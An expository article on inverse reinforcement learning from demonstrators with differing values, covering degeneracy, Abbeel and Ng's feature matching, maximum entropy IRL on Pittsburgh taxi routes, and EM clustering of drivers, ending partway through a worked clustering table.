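# Inverse reinforcement learning from people with different values

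## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what goes wrong when demonstrators disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how good each state or action is, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed.

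Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the approach in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a way to explain how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a given domain. Economists were already doing something similar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how econometrics and machine learning separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics for inferring preferences from choices made over time.

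The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour the system learns from. Existing methods typically assume a single demonstrator, or several with identical objectives, as Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. But people often have different objectives when they drive, cook or give orders to a robot.

### A drive as a decision problem

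As a driver crosses a city, the car is at each moment in some state, which includes its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The driver picks an action, such as braking, overtaking or turning right, and the action leads to a new state, partly by chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a demonstration is one recorded trajectory. The driver's policy is the rule that determines which action the driver takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

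A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so the driver's total is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. A driver with a very low γ would overtake at once without considering the queue at the next lights. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total discounted reward. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

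### Copying the driver or inferring the reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. In behaviour cloning, an engineer collects pairs of states and actions and trains a model to predict the action from the state. This is easy and often works. Its best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes. If a car controlled by the model drifts a little from the demonstrator's path, it can reach a state the demonstrator never visited, where the model predicts badly and the car drifts further.

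The same textbook compares the two approaches using the example of a drive across a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. IRL can infer that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then look for such roads anywhere on the map.

A reward can carry over to a changed road network because it separates what the driver wants from how the roads are laid out, while a policy mixes the two. If the city closes a bridge, the old policy is out of date, but a planner can combine the old reward with the new map. Economists rely on the same separation to predict the effects of untried laws. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so high, and have varied so little, that past data provide almost no evidence about the effects of a lower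 tax. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route preference function, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### From features to choices

Driving is a good case for IRL because its trade-offs are hard to write down. Few people could state how many minutes a near miss is worth. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used driving as their example of such a task, and assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

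R = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each feature f is a measurable property of the situation, such as distance to the next car, and each weight w is how much that feature counts for this person. Without discounting, the reward of a whole trajectory is the weighted sum of its feature totals. The weights are easy to interpret because the ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature the person would trade for a unit of the other. But the reward function is only as good as its list of features. "Known" means that somebody chose them, and if a driver cares about something missing from the list, such as a quiet street, no weight represents it.

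Real drivers do not always choose the best option, so most methods need a model of imperfect choice. In the usual model, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + …]

The relative probability of two trips depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the trips are equally likely, and if the difference is large, the driver is nearly certain to choose the better one. Multiplying all the weights by the same number above one makes the driver choose the better trip more consistently without changing the trade-offs.

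Rawat and Rust show that several explanations of the driver's behavior lead to this formula. Economists assume the driver always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see some of the driver's reasons. In much of the IRL literature, the randomness is part of the objective. Maximum entropy IRL, which prefers the account of the demonstrations that assumes the least, leads to the same choice rule. Other authors treat the randomness as error. These explanations can fit the data identically, but they differ on whether an unusual choice was a mistake or had a reason behind it, which matters to anyone who wants to serve the driver well.

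Sometimes there are no demonstrations, only statements that one trajectory or answer is better than another. The standard model for such pairwise comparisons dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. The probability depends only on R(A) − R(B), so choices become more consistent as the gap between the two rewards grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number captures everything that matters about an answer and that it makes no difference who is judging. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also makes the second point, noting that the model treats evaluators of differing quality as equals.

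### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even when IRL has a single demonstrator and unlimited data, many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

They characterised the whole set for problems with finitely many states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces the condition. Call the action that the policy takes a₁, and let P with a subscript stand for the table of probabilities with which an action leads from each state to each other state. A reward vector R explains the policy exactly when, for every other action a,

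(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The second bracket turns immediate rewards into long-run value under the observed policy, and the first compares where a₁ leads with where a would have led. So the condition requires that the driver never do better by switching. R = 0 satisfies it trivially, and any solution multiplied by a positive number is another solution. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that most clearly separates the driver's action from the next best, with a penalty on large rewards. These are sensible tie-breakers, but they express the engineer's taste in explanations and are not evidence about the driver.

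The Boltzmann rule eliminates the zero reward in most cases, because a driver who valued nothing would choose at random, but much of the ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability can always serve as the reward. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it amounts to behaviour cloning, because it gives a high value to turning right at the junction on the grounds that the driver usually turns right there. If the road beyond the junction were moved, this reward would still favour the turn, while one based on speed limits and stop signs would not.

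Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They generated small artificial environments that shared one reward but differed in how actions led to new states. They gave each method 100 expert trajectories and tested it in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The score was the worst shortfall from the best possible result, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. When the ten training environments were evenly varied, IRL trained in one of them scored 18.2, slightly worse than behaviour cloning at 15.1. IRL that cycled through all ten scored 3.2.

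Not all of that gain comes from learning a reward, since an imitation method trained on several environments reached 4.9. In a more uneven set of environments, cycling through all ten barely beat cloning (19.6 against 20.0). The algorithm did clearly better than cloning only when it chose where to request the next demonstration (12.6).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for demonstrators who follow a Boltzmann-type choice rule, behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, as can behavior in the same environment under two discount factors. Rawat and Rust add that only a constant remains undetermined, and it does not affect any choice. Observing the same person in different situations is therefore what makes the reward identifiable. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same across those situations, so it does not apply when the demonstrations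 come from people with different rewards.

### Two drivers and one fitted reward

For example, suppose we describe each driving trip by two features, progress and close passes. The fast trip, (3, 1), makes three units of progress with one close pass, and the careful trip, (2, 0), makes two units with none. A cautious driver has weights (1, −2), so one close pass cancels out two units of progress. A hurried driver has weights (1, 0) and is indifferent to close passes.

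| Driver | Weights | Reward of fast trip | Reward of careful trip | Share of fast trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Hurried | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 73% |

The last column comes from the Boltzmann rule. The fast trip is one unit worse for the cautious driver, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and one unit better for the hurried driver, which gives 0.73.

A method that assumes a shared objective fits one reward to the pooled trips of both drivers. If each driver contributes the same number of trips, half of the pooled trips are fast. Only rewards that value the two trips equally predict an even split, so the fitted weights must add up to zero. Both (1, −1) and (0, 0) satisfy this. An assistant using this reward has no basis for choosing a trip for either driver, although each has a clear preference. If it tosses a coin, each driver loses half a unit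 of reward per trip on average. Behaviour cloning does no better, because a policy copied from the pooled trips also chooses each trip half the time.

More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of indifference more precise. Data from a second situation can determine the weights, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both drivers also choose between (3, 0) and (2, 0) on an empty road, and each takes the faster trip 73% of the time. The pooled weights are then exactly (1, −1), the midpoint between the two drivers' weights, and the assistant is still indifferent when close passes are at stake.

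The failure is different when one group provides more of the demonstrations. If cautious drivers provide three trips for every one from a hurried driver, 38% of the pooled trips are fast, and the fitted reward recommends the careful trip to everyone, including the hurried drivers, who want the fast one.

Pooling the records also hides the disagreement itself. A city of drivers who cannot tell the two trips apart would produce the same even split as a city divided in half. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical treatment of how language models learn from preferences, reports more generally that when judges have different preferences, pairwise comparisons alone do not identify the mix of types among them, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In the driving example, a simpler remedy is to record who took each trip. Over a hundred trips, the cautious driver will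 take the fast one about 27 times and the hurried driver about 73 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) likewise recommends using the identity of the source when many people contribute demonstrations.

### Four ways in which demonstrators differ

Two people may behave differently simply because a task has several good solutions. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) found in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* that models built to encode a single behaviour generalise poorly when experts use more than one. Otherwise the difference may lie in values, skill, beliefs or circumstances, and all four can produce the same choice frequencies. For example, a driver who takes the fast trip 73% of the time could be the hurried driver, whose values give close passes no weight. The driver could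 also be any of three with the cautious weights of (1, −2), whose choices reflect their skill, beliefs or circumstances.

One driver is a novice who is too busy with the gears to consider close passes. Another wrongly believes that the fast trip involves no close pass, so the choice appears to be between (3, 0) and (2, 0), and the fast trip is better by one unit. The last is well informed and competent, but roadworks have cut the progress of the careful trip from two units to none. The fast trip now has a reward of 1 and the careful trip a reward of 0, so the fast trip is again better by one unit.

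*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) models the members of a society as roughly agreeing on what each value means but differing in how much weight they give it.

Demonstrators who differ only in skill have the same reward weights, but some act on them better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* models two kinds of imperfection in each demonstrator, a bias in the reward they act on and a variance in their actions. Random error alone can raise a cautious driver's share of fast trips towards 50% but never past it, so the novice's 73% requires a bias.

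The demonstrator's beliefs enter the model as the probabilities they assign to what will happen next. Many economic models assume that these match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. When the reward is known, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning as the reward and inferred what servers believed about their own serves.

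Circumstances are the options and limits the person faced, such as the roads that were open, the car, and the rules. Shah and colleagues separate the constraints that all demonstrators share from each demonstrator's preferences.

The discount factor does not clearly belong under any of the four. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function and differ only in how far ahead they look. A short horizon might reflect a considered preference for the present, or a failure to plan that the person would be glad to have corrected.

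Personalisation, meaning that the system acts for each user by that user's own reward function, should be based on users' values. Suppose an assistant chooses for all four 73% drivers on an ordinary day, when the careful road is clear and the fast one has one close pass. Only the hurried driver is better off with the fast trip. An assistant that copied the other three would repeat the novice's oversight and the second driver's mistake, and would keep avoiding roadworks that are no longer there. Each of those three drivers would lose a unit of reward per trip. The assistant still needs to know about the other differences, but for different purposes. Circumstances determine which options it evaluates with the driver's reward weights, a false belief is a reason to tell the driver about the close pass, and a lack of skill is a reason to offer help.

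A designer who may set aside errors and false beliefs might wrongly set aside any preference that looks odd, and sometimes the driver knows the road better than the system does. The share of fast trips is 73% in every case, so it cannot show whether the driver's choice reflects a preference, an error or a false belief. Researchers have proved more general results of this kind for demonstrators whose rationality is unknown. It can help to watch the same driver after the roadworks end, or to mention the close pass and see whether the choice changes.

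Another option is to ask the driver, provided the model contains something the driver would recognise. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, earlier attempts at personalisation need hand-designed features, cannot be interpreted in terms of values, or adapt poorly to users with different preferences.

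## Highway driving in five styles and taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Early IRL systems described every driver with a short list of hand-picked features. Two studies established this approach. The first, from 2004, used a highway simulator and learned a separate reward for each driving style. The second, from 2008, used the GPS records of taxi drivers and fitted one reward to 25 drivers. Newer methods have surpassed both, but later route planners and driving models still use their mathematics.

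### Feature expectations

Engineers usually adjusted reward functions by hand until the robot behaved as intended. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted to learn the task from an expert instead. They aimed for a policy that would earn nearly as much reward as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward weights, and they did not insist on finding those weights.

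Their method relies on a policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted feature totals that the policy produces on average:

μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …]

Here π is the policy, f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and E is the average over random outcomes. If a feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, its entry in μ(π) is the expected discounted time the car spends there. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward for any weights.

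A near match is almost as good. Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learned policy comes within a distance ε of them. The difference in total reward is then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second step uses the convention that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which only fixes the scale of the reward.

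Matching the expert's features avoids the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, because a policy that does so performs nearly as well as the expert under every set of weights that might explain the behaviour. But this guarantee only covers the environment in which the policy achieved the match. If the road network changes, a planner has to compute a new policy from the weights, which the guarantee does not cover.

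### The projection algorithm

Each policy is now a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the algorithm has to reach the expert's point. Abbeel and Ng gave two versions. One chooses the weights by solving the same optimisation problem as a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The other, the projection algorithm, is simpler:

1. Estimate the expert's point μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations.
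2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations. Call this point μ̄.
3. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the arrow from the current point to the expert's. Stop if the arrow is no longer than ε.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·f, and compute its feature expectations μ.
5. Draw the line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μ_E, and return to step 3.

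Suppose a driver spends 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle lane and the rest in the left lane. The two features are the shares of time in the right and middle lanes, so the expert's point is (0.6, 0.2). If the first policy always stays in the left lane, its point is (0, 0) and the first weights are (0.6, 0.2). On an empty road, the best policy for these weights stays in the right lane, at (1, 0). On the line between (0, 0) and (1, 0), the closest point to the expert is (0.6, 0). The next weights are (0, 0.2), and the best policy for them stays in the middle lane. After one more projection, the distance to the expert has fallen from 0.63 to 0.10.

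The weights (0, 0.2) give no value to the right lane, although the driver uses it most, because they only reflect what the policies found so far lack. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares choosing the weights, in the support vector version, to training a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

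The final point is usually a blend of several policies. To reproduce the blend, the program picks one at random before each trip and follows it to the end. In the example, it would stay in the right lane throughout about half its trips, even if the driver changed lanes during every trip. Alternatively, a person can look through the policies and choose one, since at least one must be nearly as good as the expert's.

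Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a limited number of rounds. They also proved that, with k features, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's reward with probability 1 − δ. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible reward and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The formula covers the worst case, and their driving experiment used one demonstration per style.

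### Five styles in a highway simulator

In the simulator, the car drove along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any lane or off the road on either side, and sometimes it had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Fifteen features described each moment. Five recorded which lane the car was in or which side of the road it had driven off, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, to the nearest car length.

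One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, then preferred lanes further to the right, with driving off the road as the last choice. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane but went off the road to avoid cars, while the "right lane nasty" driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else.

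The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each demonstration, then inspected the resulting policies and chose one. The table lists six of the feature weights that produced each chosen policy.

| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
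| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policies reproduced all five styles. The nasty driver was in collision 11.7% of the time, and the policy learned from it 13.3% of the time. The nice driver never collided, and the policy learned from it almost never did. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so the researchers could not measure how much reward the learned policies lost.

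Most of the weights make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the two nice styles and a clearly positive one for the two nasty styles. The weights in the last two rows also distinguish two drivers that a count of collisions would not. The right-lane-nasty driver and the middle-lane driver were each in collision for 6.0% of the samples, but the first was aiming at the cars and the second was ignoring them. The collision weight is the largest in the right-lane-nasty row, while in the middle-lane row it is only about 1% of the weight on the middle lane.

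Other weights are misleading. The middle-lane driver never left the middle lane, so the demonstration couldn't show which of the other lanes was worse, yet the right lane has a far more negative weight than the left. The nasty driver's apparent dislike of the left side of the road probably means only that there were no cars to hit there.

The algorithm produced five different rewards because the researchers had already separated the recordings by style and ran it once on each. They also knew which style they were looking for when they inspected the policies. If they had merged the ten minutes of driving into one recording, the algorithm would have tried to match the five drivers' average, which was 4.7% of the time in collision, 21% off the road on the right and 34% in the middle lane. None of the five drove like that. The algorithm's guarantee would not have prevented this, because it covers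 how close the learned policy comes to the average driving, not to each driver's own. The two nice drivers would have received a car that has collisions, although they never hit anything themselves. Methods that sort unlabelled recordings by style came later.

### Choosing among the behaviours that match

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the goal of matching features but pointed out that many behaviours match them and that Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among these. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives the example of someone who drives 136.3 miles on the interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

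Their solution was the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, the principle selects the most even one, so that the model contains no preferences beyond those needed for the match. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

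−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1, where each sum runs over all trajectories. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here w for the features and λ for the total probability, and to set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

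This is the Boltzmann rule, and the multipliers w are the reward weights.

It remains to find the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of the features under the model, so

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. The weight on interstate miles goes down if the model predicts more of them than the drivers covered, and up if it predicts fewer. When the gradient reaches zero, the counts match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. In a road network, where a turn always leads to the same place, L(w) has no local maximum below the global one where the search could get stuck.

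The cautious driver from the previous section chose between a fast trip with features (3, 1) and a careful trip with features (2, 0), and took the fast one 27% of the time. The observed feature counts therefore average (2.27, 0.27). With both weights at zero, the model expects (2.5, 0.5), so the gradient is (−0.23, −0.23) and both weights fall together. They stop at (−0.5, −0.5), where the model exactly matches how often the driver chose each trip. But the true weights were (1, −2), and the fitted ones imply that the driver dislikes making progress. Maximum entropy gives a single distribution over routes, but it can't determine a separate weight for each of two features that always rise and fall together in the data.

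A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected feature counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from each road segment to the destination. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses the turn probabilities to calculate how often a driver would use each segment under the model. Multiplying these frequencies by the segments' features gives the expected feature counts. The 2008 method was only approximate for settings where actions have random results. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later presented an exact version in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

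### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The researchers gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over about three months, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the GPS records to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and split the records into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% of the trips as too short, noisy or circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

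Each road segment had features for its road type, speed category and number of lanes, and each junction had features for the kind of turn, making 22 in all. A route's features were its miles in each category and its number of each kind of turn. The destination defined a separate decision problem rather than a feature, but all the problems shared the same weights, so a trip to the airport could help predict a trip to a hospital.

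Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with three others. The simplest assumed that drivers take the fastest route, given the speed category of each road. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for reward weights under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, with a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the expert's behaviour. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, the method allows some violations of the margin, so it can handle an imperfect expert. Ziebart and colleagues argued that it still does badly when no single reward makes the observed behaviour clearly the best. A group with different preferences would probably produce such behaviour too.

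The remaining baseline applied the Boltzmann rule to each turn rather than to whole routes, so a route's probability depends on how the roads branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. On the way back, the roads branch differently, so the probabilities change. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

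The researchers gave every model the start and end of each test trip and compared the predicted route with the driver's actual one.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log-probability of actual routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn by turn, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
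| Turn by turn, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better on every measure, but it beat the turn-by-turn model by only one or two percentage points in predicting a single route. Its gain in log-probability was more substantial. In natural logarithms, the gain means that maximum entropy typically gave the drivers' actual routes almost three times as much probability as the turn-by-turn model did.

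In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues raised the scores to 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of trips, while the fastest-route baseline stayed at about 72.5% and 44.0%. They added the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, and gave every road segment its own weight. The route scores don't show how much each change contributed. For next-turn prediction, adding the time and traffic information raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

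### One set of weights for 25 drivers

Ziebart and colleagues noted that they could have fitted weights for each driver, but they pooled all 25 to learn what they called the drivers' collective utility function. This suited their goal of recommending routes that an efficient taxi driver would take. The drivers had the same job in the same city, and the researchers wanted their shared expertise.

Their own survey suggests that pooling would be much less suitable for ordinary drivers. They asked 21 college students to choose among labelled routes on four maps, under six conditions such as the morning rush hour or fresh snow. For the pair of places the students knew best, no more than eight students (38%) chose the same route under any condition. Only six students kept to one route under all six conditions.

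The researchers published the full counts for this pair of places, so it is possible to calculate how well a system could do by giving everybody the same recommendation. Recommending the most popular route under each condition would match 42 of the 126 choices, or a third. Always recommending route A would do equally well, because no other route was more popular under any condition. Most of the students changed their route with the conditions, but they changed in different ways. So in this case, context is useful only to a system that also has information about the preferences of the person using it. The sample is small, and this pair of places produced the most disagreement of the four pairs.

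The students also rated driving situations, and nine disliked exploring unfamiliar areas while eight liked it. A shared weight for unfamiliar roads would be close to zero, as if the students were indifferent to them. Pooling the cautious and hurried drivers produced the same error.

The maximum entropy model does not represent such disagreement separately, so a pooled fit treats it as inconsistent choice. Ziebart and colleagues attributed the variation their model did not explain to unobserved influences, which include differences between drivers. These differences may explain why the model missed the 90% mark on some of the 47% of trips where it did so. Missing features or GPS errors may explain others, and the pooled scores are not enough to distinguish these causes.

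In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) gave more direct evidence from a highway dataset. They fitted maximum entropy IRL to real drivers twice, once with a separate reward for each driver and once with a single reward for all of them. Their method was close to that of 2008, with a weighted sum of chosen features, but instead of summing over every possible trajectory, they generated a limited set of plausible ones for each situation, with different lane changes and speeds. On driving held out from training, the personal rewards significantly reduced the error in what they called human likeness. The personal rewards could easily have done worse than the shared one, because each was fitted to less data.

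Some methods fall between learning one reward for everyone and learning one for each person. Ziebart and colleagues modelled how 12,248 Americans in a survey spent their day, with predictions that depended on each person's age, gender and other demographic information. Their model needed 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, against 122.6 for a simple model of which activity follows which. But it also used the time of day, so the gain may have little to do with demographics. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns a separate reward for each geographic region. This system can represent habits that differ between regions, but not differences between people in the same region.

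### What the chosen features bought and what they excluded

A model with few features can learn from little data. Abbeel and Ng needed two minutes of driving per style, and the first taxi model learned its weights from about 1,850 trips on a map with 300,000 segments. A method that memorises what drivers do at each junction needs examples from every junction, and often for every destination from each junction. The benefit also depends on picking the right features. In a separate test on a simulated grid, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified in advance which features carried any reward.

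The weights were also easy to read. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so they could express a turn or a mile of local road as the delay a driver would accept to avoid it. For instance, each additional road segment counted as 1.4 extra seconds, which discouraged routes made up of many short roads. A taxi driver could read such a list and disagree with it. Huang and colleagues kept a weighted sum in 2020 because it was easy to read, although neural networks could by then represent more complicated rewards.

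The simple formula may not have made route predictions much less accurate. When the Google Maps study tested several kinds of reward on a group of metropolitan areas, maximum entropy IRL predicted 45.2% of driving routes exactly with a weighted sum and 45.4% with a neural network. Adding a linear part with mostly zero weights to the network raised this to 50.1%.

The experiments were not designed to reveal what the features excluded. Abbeel and Ng's five styles differ only in how they treat lanes and collisions, which the features measured. The researchers invented both the styles and the features, so no driver in the study could want something that the model could not represent. Speed was fixed, and no feature recorded cars in other lanes. A driver who wanted to go slower, or to leave more room before changing lanes, could not have shown it.

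The researchers asked real taxi drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. On average, the drivers gave accidents 4.50, construction 4.42, the time of day 4.31, sporting events 4.27 and the weather 3.62. None of these was among the 22 features of the first model. The second model covered some of them, partly because the researchers had asked the drivers, but the researchers still decided which influences became features.

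Abbeel and Ng showed that when the features cannot fully express a reward, the policy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out. This is reassuring when the omission is small. But if a driver cares mainly about quiet streets and the features leave out noise, the learned policy can match every feature and still choose the loudest road. Later researchers, working with a robot arm, tried to fill such gaps.

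In principle, a designer can avoid omissions by adding enough features. Abbeel and Ng observed that with one feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. The second taxi model partly did this by giving each road segment its own weight. Such a weight can reflect drivers' preference for a quiet street even though nobody listed quietness as a feature. But it doesn't explain why drivers like the street, and it doesn't help find a quiet street in another city.

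## Grouping demonstrators when nobody has labelled their goals

Abbeel and Ng could learn five driving rewards because they had sorted their recordings by style beforehand. Most collections of demonstrations have no such labels. The trips of a taxi fleet, for example, show which roads the drivers took but not which drivers were in a hurry. Sorting the trips by goal requires knowing the goals, which in turn have to be learned from sorted trips. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem by starting with a guess at the goals, sorting the demonstrations accordingly, using the sorted demonstrations to improve the guess, and repeating. Many later methods build on this one and share some of its weaknesses.

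### Sorting drivers and fitting rewards in turn

Sorting demonstrators into groups is easy when each group's reward is known. The cautious driver from the earlier example takes the fast trip 27% of the time, and the hurried driver 73%. Suppose an unknown driver is equally likely to be either, and takes one fast trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the driver is hurried is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. Each further fast trip multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each careful trip divides them by the same number. Four fast trips out of five therefore give odds of 2.7³, or about 20 to 1, so the driver is 95% likely to be hurried.

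When the rewards are unknown too, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use expectation maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels. The engineer chooses the number of clusters, K. The program gives each cluster j random reward weights w_j and a random share ρ_j of the population, then alternates between two steps:

1. Expectation: for each trajectory i, compute the probability that it belongs to cluster j, z_ij = ρ_j P(τ_i | w_j) / Σ_k ρ_k P(τ_i | w_k).
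2. Maximisation: set each cluster's share ρ_j to the average of its z_ij over all trajectories, and choose the weights w_j that maximise Σ_i z_ij log P(τ_i | w_j).

P(τ_i | w_j) is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with weights w_j would take all the actions in trajectory i. The second step is ordinary IRL, except that each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the cluster, so an ambiguous trajectory counts partly towards several clusters.

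For example, suppose four drivers make ten trips each, of which 8, 7, 3 and 2 are fast. The program starts with two equal clusters, and its starting weights happen to predict 60% fast trips in cluster A and 40% in cluster B. The last four columns give each driver's probability of belonging to cluster A.

| Round | Fast trips in A | Fast trips in B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
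| 1 | 60% | 40% | 92% | 84% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 99% | 96% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% | >99% | 99% | 1% | <1% |

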